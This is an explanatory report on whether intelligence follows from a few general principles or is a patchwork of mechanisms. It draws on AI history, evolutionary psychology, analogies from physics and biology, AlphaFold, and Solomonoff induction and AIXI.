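# Are there general principles of intelligence that could guide the building of intelligent machines?

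## The two views and what they disagree about

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI), psychology and philosophy have long disagreed about whether intelligence follows from a few general principles. A general principle is a compact statement that holds across many kinds of tasks and systems and helps someone predict or design something. The usual example is Newton's law of gravitation, a short formula that covers planets, comets, tides and cannonballs. The unified view is that a few principles of this sort explain intelligence and could guide its construction. The patchwork view is that intelligence is a collection of separate mechanisms, each suited to its own kind of problem, and that no compact theory explains them all.

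This report's working definition of intelligence comes from the computer scientist John McCarthy. In *What is Artificial Intelligence?* (2007), he defined it as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world", and added that people, many animals and some machines have it in varying kinds and degrees.

An engineer who accepts the unified view has reason to look for the principles before building much. One who accepts the patchwork view will expect to solve vision, language and planning one at a time, and then have to make the solutions work together.

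### McCarthy, Minsky and the Swiss Army knife

McCarthy, who drafted the mid-1950s funding request that gave artificial intelligence its name, expected the field to need great ideas more than large budgets. Half-jokingly, he put the price of human-level AI at 1.7 Einsteins, two Maxwells, five Faradays and three-tenths of a Manhattan Project, with the project coming after the breakthroughs. Guillén Torres, in *The True Father of Artificial Intelligence*, dates the remark to 1978. Einstein and Maxwell each explained a huge range of phenomena with a few equations. Salamon, Rayhawk and Kramár (2010), in *How Intelligible is Intelligence?*, take McCarthy to mean that a compact theory, comparable to special relativity, could capture the critical parts of human-level intelligence.

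That reading is probably too strong, because McCarthy wanted compact ideas but expected to need several. At a 1984 conference, he told the journalist George Johnson that "all we lack is one Einstein" might turn out to be true. But he thought it more likely, Johnson (1984) reports in *The State of the Art*, that AI was a difficult science like genetics, where about a century separated Mendel's pea experiments from the discovery of the double helix. In 2007 he denied that intelligence is a single thing, writing that it "involves mechanisms", only some of which researchers understood. The slides of McCarthy (2004), for a talk on human-level AI, include the line "Wanted: General theory of special tricks", which comes close to stating both views at once. By tricks he meant heuristics, which are rules of thumb that work in some range of cases and fail outside it. For example, counting the pieces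 is usually a good way to judge a chess position, but it can mislead when a player is two moves from checkmate.

Marvin Minsky, who founded the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology with McCarthy, did not expect a compact theory. In *Intelligence and Resourcefulness*, a section of his 1986 book *The Society of Mind*, he asked what magical trick makes people intelligent and answered, "The trick is that there is no trick." People have many imperfect methods for each kind of goal, and when one fails, another takes over. In *Logical vs. Analogical or Symbolic vs. Connectionist or Neat vs. Scruffy*, Minsky (1990) told his colleagues to look to biology instead of physics, because "thousands of different, specialized sub-systems" carry out the brain's functions.

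Minsky's example was the sentence "Mary gave Jack the book". A listener forms a picture of the scene, a feel for the movements, a script of how giving usually goes, some guesses about Mary's motives and some expectations about what happens next. Minsky conjectured that separate agencies in the brain hold these different representations. A mind with only one unified scheme would have nothing to fall back on when the scheme failed. This is a good argument that capable minds need a variety of representations, but it doesn't explain where the variety comes from.

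In *Beyond intuition and instinct blindness* (1994), the psychologist Leda Cosmides and the anthropologist John Tooby answered this with an argument from evolution. They attacked what they called the obsessive search for a mental architecture that is "general purpose and initially content-free". They argued that natural selection builds complex machinery only for adaptive problems, meaning problems that recur over generations and whose solution helps an organism reproduce. Avoiding predators and choosing food are examples. The same basic nerve tissue runs web-spinning in spiders, star navigation in birds and speech in people, so these abilities depend on how evolution has arranged the tissue for each job.

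*The Modular Nature of Human Intelligence* uses the smell of dung as an example. A person should back away from dung because it is a source of disease, while a female dung fly should approach it to lay her eggs. The smell alone doesn't determine which response is right, so each species needs circuits with facts about its own life built in. A mechanism that works for one kind of problem and relies on facts specific to that problem is called domain-specific. A module is a part of a mind or program that is specialised for one job and largely separate from the rest. *Modularity in Cognition* discusses the philosopher Jerry Fodor's 1983 account of modules, in which this separation is a matter of degree.

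The popular image for this position is the Swiss Army knife, with a blade for each task. Salamon and colleagues credit the image to Cosmides and Tooby, while the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Psychology* credits the psychologist Steven Pinker.

Accepting that the mind evolved does not commit anyone to the view that it consists of specialized modules. In *Evolutionary Psychology and the Massive Modularity Hypothesis*, the philosopher Richard Samuels grants evolutionary psychologists their central commitments but finds their endorsement of a thoroughly modular mind unwarranted. The physicist Michael Nielsen makes a simpler objection in *Is there a simple algorithm for intelligence?*, an appendix to his textbook *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*. He concedes that the brain has many regions with different functions, but says those differences could still arise from common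 underlying principles, much as gravity produces the different motions of comets and planets.

### Four questions that people run together

Nielsen and Minsky are partly answering different questions, though they can seem to contradict each other. Some vocabulary from machine learning helps to separate the questions.

A learning algorithm is the procedure that turns data or experience into a skill, and is distinct from the skill itself. A neural network is a program made of many simple units joined by connections of adjustable strength. In a network that reads handwriting, the learning algorithm is the rule for strengthening and weakening connections after each mistake, and the skill is the resulting pattern of connection strengths. That pattern may consist of millions of numbers even when the rule fits on a page.

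Every learner also has an inductive bias, meaning the assumptions that make it prefer some generalisations over others that fit the data equally well. Given the series 2, 4, 8, a learner that assumes doubling predicts 16, while one that assumes the gaps grow by two each time predicts 14, and both rules fit the series. Minsky argued, against researchers who wanted networks with as little built-in structure as possible, that even a seemingly neutral design contains an assumption about which things count as similar.

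With those terms in hand, the four questions are these:

- **Breadth.** Can a system handle many different kinds of task?
- **One theory.** Does a single theory explain all intelligence, in people, animals and machines?
- **Simple procedure.** Can a simple process, with enough time and experience, produce an intelligent system?
- **Simple mechanism.** Is the finished system simple inside?

Breadth is the easiest to observe and the easiest to read too much into, because it can come from a single general ability or from a large, well-connected collection of specialised ones. A large language model (a neural network trained to predict text and then trained further to answer, reason and act) can write a sonnet and fix a computer program, but this doesn't show that one general ability underlies both. Cosmides and Tooby take from the nineteenth-century psychologist William James the idea that people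 behave more flexibly than other animals because they have more instincts, since connecting more specialised circuits widens the range of problems they can solve together.

Having a procedure for building intelligent machines is also different from having a theory of intelligence. McCarthy grants in his 2004 slides that a learning or evolutionary system might reach human-level performance "without the understanding". Its builders would then have a working method but still be unable to say what intelligence is, or whether the same account applies to an octopus.

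The difference between a simple procedure and a simple mechanism matters most for this debate, and natural selection is the clearest example of it. The procedure is simple: organisms vary, offspring inherit some of the variation, and variants that leave more offspring become more common. Over hundreds of millions of years, this has produced the eye, the liver and the spider's web-spinning program, none of which is simple. So a person can consistently believe that a simple procedure can produce intelligence and that the result will be an intricate mess. Cosmides and Tooby themselves rely on a simple process to explain how the mind got its many specialised parts.

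Nielsen puts rough numbers on the same gap. Human and chimpanzee DNA differ at about 125 million positions. Each position holds one of four chemical letters, which takes two bits to record, so the difference comes to 250 million bits. If half of that concerns the brain, the brain's share is 125 million bits, about as much information as 25 million words of English. The adult brain has something like 100 trillion connections, and even a crude description of them would take about 70 quadrillion bits, more than half a billion times as much. The 125 million bits cover only what separates people from chimpanzees, but the description would still be more than ten million times larger than the whole human genome, which holds roughly 6 billion bits.

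The genes therefore cannot list the brain's connections one by one, so growth and experience must fill in most of the detail. This is decent evidence that the genetic recipe is far shorter than a full description of the brain, but weaker evidence that the recipe is simple. Twenty-five million words is plenty of room for a long catalogue of special-purpose modules. Even Nielsen, who hopes for simple principles, doubts that anyone will ever write an intelligent program in a thousand lines of code.

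Much of the patchwork side's case, such as the many brain regions and instincts, concerns the finished mechanism, while much of the unified side's hope concerns the procedure that produces it. Both sides could be right about these and still disagree about whether one theory covers all the cases. They also disagree about whether knowing a simple procedure would be enough for a builder, given how long evolution took to get results from its own.

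### A complex set of principles

Some writers accept that intelligence has principles but deny that they are few. In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2002) called intelligence "the complex expression of a complex set of principles". He blamed AI's past failures on "physics envy", the search for one simple process that would explain everything. He argued that researchers had treated logic, parallelism and randomness in turn as the key to intelligence, and had left out most of what a mind does. He compared this to knowing that a bicycle is made of atoms without knowing which atoms to use or where to put them.

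Yudkowsky cites Cosmides and Tooby with approval, but his picture of the mind differs from the Swiss Army knife, whose blade still cuts if the corkscrew breaks off. He compares the parts of a mind to organs such as the heart, which is specialised for an internal function that everything else depends on. He expected general intelligence to come from many interdependent subsystems of this sort, so how they fit together is part of the theory.

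He also distinguished generic methods from general programs, writing that "genericity is not the same as generality". Neural networks and simulated evolution are *generic* because an engineer can apply them to almost any problem of the right shape, but that does not make the resulting program *general*. Neural networks took over the field a decade later, which gives reason to question his suspicion of generic methods. The distinction holds whether or not that suspicion was right, since one learning algorithm can produce many narrow programs.

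The weakness of this middle position is that it doesn't specify how large the complex set is. If the set has ten members, a student could learn it from a textbook, and the unified view is nearly right. With ten thousand members, it is closer to a parts catalogue, and the position is hard to distinguish from Minsky's. David Marr, a pioneer of the computational study of vision, allowed for cases at that extreme, in which many processes interact and no description is simpler than the interaction itself.

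### Which principles a builder could use

"General principle" also covers several different things, and they are not equally useful to someone with a machine to build.

| Kind of principle | Example | What a builder gets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Measure | Universal intelligence, the ability to reach goals averaged over all computable environments | In theory, a way to rank finished designs |
| Upper limit | AIXI, an ideal agent with unlimited computing power | A ceiling, and something to approximate |
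| Law | A scaling law, a measured formula relating a model's error to its size, its data or its computing budget | A forecast of what more resources will buy |
| Learning algorithm | Adjusting a network's connections to shrink its errors | A procedure to run |
| Design rule | Provide several methods, so that another can take over when one fails | Advice for a particular choice, with exceptions |

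Universal intelligence shows how little a measure can offer in the workshop. Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025), in *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research*, give the definition by the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter as a weighted sum:

Υ(π) = Σ w(μ) · V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ runs over every environment in the set, V is the agent's expected performance in that environment, and w is the weight the environment gets. An engineer could, in principle, use this sum to say which of two robots is more intelligent, but it doesn't describe what either robot should have inside. Someone must also choose the weights, which determine how much desert navigation counts relative to chess.

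Hutter's AIXI is an agent that does as well as possible by a standard of this kind, but it needs more computing power than any real machine could have. An upper limit on performance can still be useful if its formula includes something the builder can change. Sadi Carnot's limit on the efficiency of steam engines depends on the difference between the hot and cold temperatures, so it gave engineers a reason to want hotter boilers.

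A scaling law is more practical, because it helps a company decide how large a model to train. But it applies only to the family of systems that researchers measured, and doesn't help anyone invent a different one. A learning algorithm helps most directly, since the builder runs it, though possibly without understanding what comes out. Working engineers mostly use design rules, such as "Match the learner's inductive bias to the regularities of the problem." This is sound advice, but the builder still has to find out what the regularities are.

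Minsky recommends diversity for every mind, whatever problems it has to solve, and that is a general design rule. It concerns how to organise many mechanisms, and it could hold even if no general principle explained how the mechanisms themselves work.

Evidence for one kind of principle is therefore poor evidence for another. For example, a proof that an ideal agent exists does not show that a compact design rule exists, and a learning algorithm can work even if there is no theory of why it does.

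### Does the desert ant solve our problem or its own?

Oldenburg and colleagues define two opposing positions. Intelligence realism is the view that a single universal computational process constitutes intelligence in all systems, that science can discover this process, and that one can meaningfully rank systems by how closely they approximate it. Intelligence pluralism is the view that intelligence consists of many processes with no common scale, that researchers can understand each one only within its own ecological and evolutionary context, and that ranking different systems is impossible or meaningless.

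These are stronger than the unified and patchwork views. Minsky held the patchwork view but still talked freely about making machines more intelligent. People also mix the positions. A researcher may believe in one underlying process but test each skill separately because no usable universal test exists.

The pluralist's best example is the desert ant. It forages over nearly featureless ground and finds its way back by path integration, keeping a running total of the distance and direction it has travelled. An ant that has gone 30 metres east and then 40 metres north is 50 metres from its nest, and the total gives it a straight line home, roughly to the south-west. In a forest full of obstacles and landmarks, this method would do badly, and an animal that remembered landmarks would do better. The pluralist concludes that either no universal best method exists, or what is best depends on context,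 which undermines the claim to universality.

The realist replies that the ant and the landmark user, or the ant and a human walker, are using different means to approximate solutions to one abstract problem, planning the best path under uncertainty. This keeps the unity, but it commits the realist to the claim that "path planning" is a real kind of problem, which exists whether or not anyone analyses the ant that way. The shared description also becomes less specific as it covers more creatures. A builder who knows only that the robot must plan well under uncertainty still has to find out about the terrain and the sensors, which is most of the work.

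The pluralist replies that "path planning" is a description human observers apply to the ant's behaviour afterwards, and that ants and people are different agents solving different problems in different environments. This view has a more serious drawback than the opposing one. If each creature sets its own problem and its own standard, every species that has survived is intelligent, and the word no longer distinguishes anything. Oldenburg and colleagues accept this consequence: "A concept that applies to everything explains nothing". They suggest that pluralists study other properties instead, such as a system's efficiency or the danger it poses to others.

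The pluralist reply also depends on an inconsistency. When Oldenburg and colleagues set out the example, they describe the ant as measuring distance and direction, but in the reply the ant is merely "following chemical gradients". An animal can follow a scent without any record of where it is, so describing it as navigating might well be the observer's invention. But path integration requires the animal to keep track of its position relative to the nest, and it is hard to explain what that record is for without mentioning the problem of getting home. Sailors did the same calculation with a compass and an estimate of speed, and called it dead reckoning.

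This example modestly favors the realist, because the ant and the sailor share a problem and even a method. But whether to trust the running total or the landmarks still depends on the surroundings, and one shared problem in navigation falls far short of showing that a single process underlies all intelligence.

Realists also make a broader argument by analogy with physics, where complicated phenomena emerge from universal laws. They see no reason why intelligence should be different. Pluralists answer that the analogy assumes intelligence has universal building blocks, which is the point in dispute.

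## What gravity, flight, fitness and protein folding suggest

A historical version of the analogy with physics doesn't assume that intelligence has universal building blocks. To an observer in the sixteenth century, the stars moved in steady arcs, the planets wandered among them, and comets appeared and vanished unpredictably. In *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*, Nielsen writes that only a foolish optimist would have expected one simple set of principles to explain everything in the sky. Newton then did so with a single law: any two bodies attract each other with a force proportional to the product of their masses, divided by the square of the distance between them. The same law explained the tides, which had seemed unrelated. Nielsen adds that quantum mechanics explains the periodic table and natural selection explains the diversity of living things.

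He concludes only that it is unwise to rule out a simple explanation of intelligence just because what brains do looks complicated. He is right, but his argument doesn't show that a simple explanation exists. The sky would have looked just as varied if comets and planets had moved for unrelated reasons, so surface variety is poor evidence either way.

*Intelligence Isn't Ineffable* makes a bolder argument. It is part of If Anyone Builds It, the online supplement to a 2025 book on AI risk by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Its main historical example is vitalism, the belief that chemistry and physics could never explain life, which the physicist Lord Kelvin still defended in 1903. It also argues that repetition is a sign of regularity, and uses the range of human abilities as an example. Bees can build hives but not dams, while more or less the same human genes produced brains that chipped handaxes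 and later designed nuclear reactors.

Vitalism failed, and biologists replaced it with a science of many thousands of particular molecules and reactions, connected by a few broad principles. So its failure counts against people who think intelligence is beyond understanding, but most supporters of the patchwork view think intelligence can be understood and that the explanation will be long.

### What general relativity added

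Newton's law took decades to win acceptance, partly because some observations seemed to contradict it. *Genesis of general relativity* (Ni, 2016) recounts three such cases, each with a different outcome. In one, Jupiter appeared to be speeding up and Saturn slowing down, but Laplace showed in 1784 that Newton's law itself produces these changes as part of a 929-year cycle. In another, Uranus strayed from its predicted path because of an unseen planet, Neptune, which astronomers found in 1846 within a degree of where Urbain Le Verrier had calculated it would be.

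The third case was Mercury. The point where it comes closest to the Sun shifts slowly from one orbit to the next, and the pull of the other planets accounts for most of the shift. In 1882 Simon Newcomb put the unexplained remainder at 43 arcseconds per century, or about a hundredth of a degree. Astronomers looked for another unseen planet, which they called Vulcan, and tried small changes to Newton's formula, but neither explained the remainder.

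Einstein's general relativity, completed in 1915, replaced the force of gravity with geometry. Mass and energy curve spacetime, and a freely falling body follows the straightest available path through it. Two travellers who walk due north from different points on the equator start out parallel and still meet at the pole, although nothing pulls them together, because the surface they walk on is curved. For a planet, the theory gives an extra shift per orbit of

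Δφ = 6πGM / (a(1 − e²)c²)

where G is Newton's gravitational constant, M the Sun's mass, a the average of the planet's nearest and farthest distances from the Sun, e a measure of how elongated the orbit is, and c the speed of light. For Mercury this comes to about a tenth of an arcsecond per orbit. Mercury completes about 415 orbits in a century, which makes 43 arcseconds. Astronomers' estimate at the time was 45, give or take 5, according to *Tests of General Relativity* (2017). Einstein had no free number to adjust, since every quantity in the formula came from other measurements.

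The theory also explained why a body's inertial mass, which measures how hard it is to accelerate, equals its gravitational mass, which measures how strongly gravity pulls on it. This equality is why a hammer and a feather fall together in a vacuum, but in Newton's mechanics it is a coincidence. By 1889 Loránd Eötvös had confirmed it to about one part in 20 million. If a falling body follows the straightest path through curved spacetime, its path doesn't depend on what it is made of, so the two masses must be equal.

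Einstein started by assuming this equality. Will (2014), in *Was Einstein Right?*, explains that a stronger version of it implies that spacetime is curved, but that several rival theories also have curved spacetime, so physicists needed further measurements to choose among them.

A comparable theory of intelligence would explain a familiar fact that now looks like a coincidence, such as that similar training procedures work on text, images and protein sequences. It would also identify data on which those procedures fail. It would predict numbers too, such as how many examples a system of a given design needs to reach a given error rate, without constants fitted to that system. Researchers who hope for a mechanics of learning want formulas of this kind. Mercury's total motion differed from the prediction of Newton's theory by about one part in twelve million, and no general account of intelligence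 makes predictions precise enough to reveal an error that small.

### Momentum or fitness

According to the wiki page *Something like realism about rationality*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo introduced the phrase "realism about rationality" in September 2018. He used it for the mindset in which intelligence is more like momentum than like evolutionary fitness, and he is sceptical of that mindset.

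Momentum is mass times velocity, so anyone who knows those two quantities for a planet or a billiard ball can calculate its momentum. Fitness is roughly the number of offspring an organism leaves on average. Biologists rely heavily on the concept, but none can write a short formula that calculates an animal's fitness from its traits. Thick fur raises fitness in Siberia and lowers it in the Sahara, and how much it matters depends on the animal's size, diet and predators. Ngo argues that there is no short formula to find, because a correct one would have to describe the whole organism and its environment.

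If he is right, the argument from handaxes to reactors is much weaker. Ngo grants that human intelligence works in domains that evolution never prepared it for. But rats also do well in subway tunnels, and that doesn't mean a short formula for fitness must exist.

Abram Demski, who studies the theory of rational agents, accepted that intelligence is closer to fitness than to momentum, but argued that biologists still have a theory of evolution and would be much worse off without it. He gave the example of kin selection, which builds on the concept of fitness. In its simplest form, a gene for helping relatives spreads when r × b is greater than c, where r is how closely the helper and the relative are related, b is how many offspring the relative gains, and c is how many the helper loses. For full siblings r is one half, so a gene for giving up one offspring to help a sibling spreads if the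 sibling gains more than two.

The Price equation shows the strength and limits of this mathematics. When offspring resemble their parents, the change in a trait's average equals the covariance between the trait and fitness, divided by average fitness. Suppose a population has 50 brown beetles, which leave three offspring each, and 50 green ones, which leave one each. The covariance is 0.5 and average fitness is 2, so the brown share should rise by 0.25, from 50 to 75 percent. Counting the offspring gives the same answer, 150 out of 200. The equation is exact, but we have to supply the numbers of offspring, and it doesn't explain why brown beetles do better.

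Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on the theory of learning agents, objected to the contrast. Physicists use momentum even though, in general relativity, it is well defined only if spacetime flattens out at great distances. She argued that there can be a fairly simple physics of planets that determines which coastlines are possible, even though nobody expects a simple equation for the coastline of Africa. In the same way, a theory of intelligence could describe the range of possible minds without describing any one in detail. She expected it to help AI engineers roughly as the theory of computational complexity helps programmers. Complexity theory can show that a problem is hopeless for large inputs, or that running many processors at once will speed it up, without supplying the best program.

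Demski and Kosoy make the stronger case on whether a useful theory could exist, but it is less clear whether such a theory would help anyone build a machine. Rohin Shah, another AI researcher, argued that imprecise theories are good for conclusions one step away. For example, a doctor who knows about natural selection can work out that overusing antibiotics breeds resistant bacteria. But a search engine sits many layers above the logic gates in its chips, and engineers can stack those layers only because each one behaves almost exactly as described. Shah doubted that a theory of rational agents would ever be precise enough to support so many layers. Daniel Filan replied that theories of management and of liberal government are at least as imprecise, and that people have built companies and states helped by them.

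Ngo later raised a doubt about reasoning from extreme cases. Einstein learned a great deal by imagining motion at the speed of light, but imagining an organism that lives forever and has endless offspring would probably not have led anyone to natural selection. Some concepts stop making sense at the extreme, and Ngo suspects that perfect rationality is one of them.

### Marr's two types of theory

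Marr (1977), in *Artificial Intelligence*, had already sorted problems by the kind of theory they allow. He separated the theory of a computation, which states what is computed and why, from the algorithms that carry it out. His example was the Fourier transform, which breaks a signal such as a sound wave into its component frequencies. Computing it directly for a signal of 1,000 measurements takes about a million multiplications. The fast Fourier transform needs about 10,000, and an arrangement of lenses can compute the transform all at once with light. The mathematics of the transform is the same in every case. Marr said that a problem whose theory can be separated from its algorithms in this way has a Type 1 theory, which only has to be found once.

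Other problems are solved only by many processes acting together, "whose interaction is its own simplest description". Marr called an account of such a problem a Type 2 theory, and his leading candidate was protein folding. A protein is a long chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. At any moment only a few of the forces among its parts matter, but those few are decisive, and they change from moment to moment. A simplified theory leaves out some of these forces, so it fails if most of them are crucial at some stage. Marr treated the two types as ends of a spectrum. In much of physics, one influence can be studied while the others are ignored, but in folding several matter about equally at once.

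He also warned that researchers can "never be quite sure" whether a Type 1 theory exists for a given problem. Failing to find one doesn't show that none exists. A large, clumsy program that works may hide a simple theory under the many small decisions that went into writing it.

The opposite mistake occurred in Marr's own field. Béla Julesz had proposed that people can tell two textures apart at a glance only if the patterns differ in simple statistics of the brightness of single points and pairs of points. The rule was simple and fitted a lot of data. Julesz then found textures that differed in the statistics of pairs and still looked the same. Marr gave up the simple theory for a more complicated one based on several grouping processes, and cautioned that a rule can predict performance very often without being the true explanation.

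### What AlphaFold shows

Protein folding, Marr's candidate, has since seen a major practical success. In 2020 DeepMind's neural network AlphaFold 2 entered CASP14, a blind test on protein structures that laboratories had measured but not yet published. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reports a median error of 0.96 ångströms in the position of the protein's backbone, against 2.8 for the next best method. For comparison, a carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide.

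AlphaFold starts by comparing a protein's sequence with those of its evolutionary relatives. If two positions in the chain tend to mutate together, they probably touch in the folded protein, because a change in one calls for a matching change in the other. The network keeps a table with an entry for every pair of positions and revises it repeatedly. Some revisions work on three positions at a time, because the three distances between them must be consistent. If A is close to B and B is close to C, then A cannot be far from C. A later stage turns the table into coordinates, and the network feeds the result back through itself several times to refine it.

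AlphaFold's design gives some support to each view. The learning algorithm was standard, but DeepMind built facts about geometry and evolution into the network, which gave it a strong inductive bias for one kind of problem. A later system, ESMFold, doesn't compare a protein with its relatives. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes how it uses a language model trained on protein sequences instead. Some of the information AlphaFold gets from a protein's relatives can therefore come from general-purpose training.

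In *How Do Proteins Fold?*, Bustamante, Kaiser and colleagues (2025) divide the folding problem into three questions: how the sequence encodes the folding, by what mechanism the chain folds, and whether anyone can predict the shape. They consider the third largely solved. On the other two, nearly seventy years of work have produced no "folding code", meaning general rules that connect a protein's sequence to how it reaches its shape, and they call AlphaFold a black box that explains little about the process. *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* (2021) dismisses as semantics the objection that a solution requires understanding, but it also concludes that the wider folding problem remains open.

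A compact theory might still be hidden in the trained network, and researchers have looked for one. *Current structure predictors are not learning the physics of protein folding* (Outeiral, Nissley and Deane, 2022) compared the intermediate shapes from eight prediction programs, including AlphaFold 2, with experiments on how proteins fold. The programs captured some information about the folding pathway, but did worse than a trivial method based on features such as chain length. *State-of-the-Art Estimation of Protein Model Accuracy Using AlphaFold* (Roney and Ovchinnikov, 2022) found evidence that AlphaFold had learned an approximate energy function, a way to score how stable a shape is, that could be used to rank candidate structures. The two results are compatible, since a system can recognise a stable shape without representing how the chain gets there.

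More recently, Mehta (2026), in *Neural spectroscopy of AlphaFold2 reveals encoded protein conformational landscapes*, weakened and slightly blurred AlphaFold's connection strengths and tracked how the predicted shapes broke down. For ubiquitin, a small, well-studied protein, the contacts broke in the order known from experiments. Random changes of the same overall size produced no meaningful structure, so the pattern depends on something the network learned. But for a protein that switches between two shapes, the method did not recover the second one, and for a third protein, which has no fixed shape, five versions of the network gave five different answers. The network seems to have learned which parts of a protein hold together, but only patchily. *AI for Biologists* (2026) similarly concludes that protein language models capture which amino acids touch but do not represent the forces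 that drive folding.

AlphaFold therefore shows that builders can get accurate predictions without a compact theory. It does not show that folding has no such theory, and Marr's warning applies to his own example. Bustamante and colleagues describe a rival idea, the foldon model, in which proteins fold in units of about 20 to 30 amino acids, always in the same order. Experiments on the protein cytochrome c fit this model. Whether it holds generally is still an open question, but if it does, folding would be much more orderly than Marr supposed, and researchers may have missed the rules by studying single amino acids instead of the units.

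RNA, a chemical relative of DNA, is a useful comparison because its folding can be split into separate problems. Its energy is roughly the sum of a term for local structures such as helices, a smaller term for how those structures pack together, and a very small term for the interaction between the two. A chemist can therefore work out the helices first and the packing afterwards. In proteins, the interaction term is too large to ignore. The size of this term gives a way to measure Marr's distinction, and it would be informative to measure something similar in minds, namely how much one part's contribution depends on what all the others are doing.

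### Engines and wings before their theories

Machines have often come before the theories that explain them. Thomas Newcomen's steam engine was pumping water out of a mine in 1712. Sadi Carnot published his analysis of heat engines in 1824, and thermodynamics took its modern form around 1850, partly through the work of the same Kelvin who later defended vitalism. Carnot's limit on the share of heat that an engine can turn into work is

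maximum efficiency = 1 − T(cold) / T(hot)

with temperatures counted from absolute zero. An engine with steam at 150 °C (423 kelvin) and a condenser at 40 °C (313 kelvin) cannot exceed about 26 percent. The limit is the same for every kind of heat engine, and that generality is also why it is no blueprint. Nothing in the formula concerns pistons, valves or even steam. Later on, theory did help produce a new machine. In the 1890s Rudolf Diesel set out to build an engine that came close to Carnot's ideal, and although he had to abandon much of the plan, the result was far more efficient than the steam engines of the day.

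Flight followed a similar course. In 1901 the Wright brothers tested some 200 small model wings in a homemade wind tunnel, and two years later they flew, using their own measurements and no satisfactory theory of lift. Mathematicians were working out that theory in the same decade, and Ludwig Prandtl's account of finite wings came at the end of the First World War. It explains why long, narrow wings, like those of albatrosses and gliders, waste less energy. One theory thus came to cover animals and machines that look and work quite differently, and supporters of the unified view hope for the same with intelligence.

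AI companies now train capable systems without a theory of why they work. These histories show that this is no reason to think such a theory is impossible, but they don't show that one will be found. Cooking, for example, still has no compact theory, even though people have cooked for far longer than they have built engines and chemistry explains much of what happens to food as it cooks.

### The failed unifications

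The theories of gravity, engines and flight are famous because they worked. Le Verrier twice explained a planet's irregular orbit by an unseen body, and most people who have heard of him know about Neptune but not about Vulcan, which doesn't exist. In 1596 Johannes Kepler wrongly explained the spacing of the planets by the five regular solids, nested one inside another. Einstein spent much of his last three decades on a unified theory of gravity and electromagnetism that never worked. The psychologist Clark Hull's theory of behaviour is a closer precedent for a theory of intelligence. In 1943 he set out to derive the behaviour of rats and people from a list of postulates and equations. He calculated the tendency to act by multiplying the strength of a habit by the strength of a drive. His system dominated American research on learning for a time, but psychologists had largely abandoned it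 by the 1960s.

Selective memory of this kind can distort an estimate badly. Suppose scholars had tried to unify 200 messy subjects and succeeded with 20. If books recorded all 20 successes but only five of the failures, a reader counting cases would put the success rate at 80 percent instead of 10. To count fairly, a reader would also have to decide which subjects resemble intelligence. Nielsen's examples come mostly from physics and chemistry. His one example from biology, natural selection, is a precedent for a simple procedure but not for a simple mechanism.

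Nielsen has another reason for optimism that doesn't depend on the success rate. He thinks a researcher who bets on a simple idea will try more things and discover more, even if the bet fails. This is a good reason for some people to look for a theory of intelligence. It is much less useful to a company deciding whether to wait for one, because that decision depends on how likely the search is to succeed.

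## Proofs about learners that work in every computable world

In 1964 the American mathematician Ray Solomonoff described a compact theory of prediction that works in every computable world, meaning any world whose probabilities a computer program could calculate. Salamon and colleagues point out that universal learners of this kind fit easily in 100 lines of Python, while Nielsen thought 1,000 lines too short for an intelligent program. However, these learners need unlimited computing power.

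### A weighted vote among programs

Solomonoff combined two old pieces of advice, according to *A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction* (2020). Epicurus recommended keeping every explanation that fits the facts, and Occam's razor recommends preferring the simplest. For a sequence of 0s and 1s, the procedure goes like this:

1. Take every program that some chosen computer can run.
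2. Throw out the programs whose output disagrees with the sequence so far.
3. Give each remaining program a weight of 2 to the power of minus its length in bits, so that each extra bit halves the weight.
4. Let the remaining programs vote on the next symbol in proportion to their weights.

A program's weight is the chance of producing it by tossing a coin for each bit. To see how the vote works, suppose only three programs exist.

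| Program | Length | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Print 0 forever | 3 bits | 1/8 |
| Repeat 01 forever | 5 bits | 1/32 |
| Repeat 01011 forever | 8 bits | 1/256 |

All three start with a 0, so the first symbol eliminates none of them. For the second symbol, the weights are in the ratio 32 to 8 to 1, and the vote gives 0 a probability of 32/41, or about 78 percent. If a 1 appears instead, the shortest program is eliminated. The other two agree on the third and fourth symbols and split on the fifth, where the vote gives 0 a probability of 8/9. If a 1 then appears, only the longest program is left, and it decides every later vote despite its small starting weight, because programs are eliminated only when the data contradict them.

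Solomonoff proved in 1978 that the full method, with all programs included, makes a limited total error:

expected total of (predicted − true probability of a 1)² ≤ (ln 2 / 2) × K

Here K is the true source's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that computes its probabilities. If the source is random, like a biased coin, the error is the distance between the predicted odds and the coin's real odds. In the example, if the true source is "repeat 01", the squared errors are about 0.61 on the second symbol, 0.01 on the fifth and zero everywhere else. The total of 0.62 is well below the limit of 1.73 for a 5-bit source.

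For a source of 100 bits, the limit on the expected total squared error is about 35, however long the sequence runs. A prediction that is off by one half adds a quarter to the total, so the method can expect to make at most about 138 errors that large. *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* explains that its predictions have to be good after that, because more large errors would push the total past the limit.

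The proof works because the true source is one of the voters, with a weight of about 2^−K. The vote therefore always gives the observed data at least about 2^−K times the probability that the true source gives it. Every bad prediction lowers the vote's probability relative to the true source's, so this minimum limits the total error.

*New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* calls this the key result justifying the method "for long sequences of low complexity". But if the shortest program for a world had a trillion bits, the limit would be about 350 billion, too high to guarantee anything useful within a human lifetime. The result also limits only errors, not computing time.

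### From prediction to action and measurement

Hutter's AIXI, which he introduced in 2000, extends Solomonoff's vote from predicting to choosing actions. At each turn, the agent acts and the environment returns an observation and a reward. AIXI keeps every environment program that fits the history so far, weighted by length as before. For each possible action, it calculates the future reward each program predicts, assuming that AIXI goes on choosing well. It averages these rewards by weight and takes the action with the highest average. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) restates the guarantee that AIXI achieves the highest expected total reward averaged over all computable environments, with simpler environments counting for more.

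Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, turned the same average into a score for any agent. They filled in the weight that the general formula leaves open:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^−K(μ) · V(π, μ)

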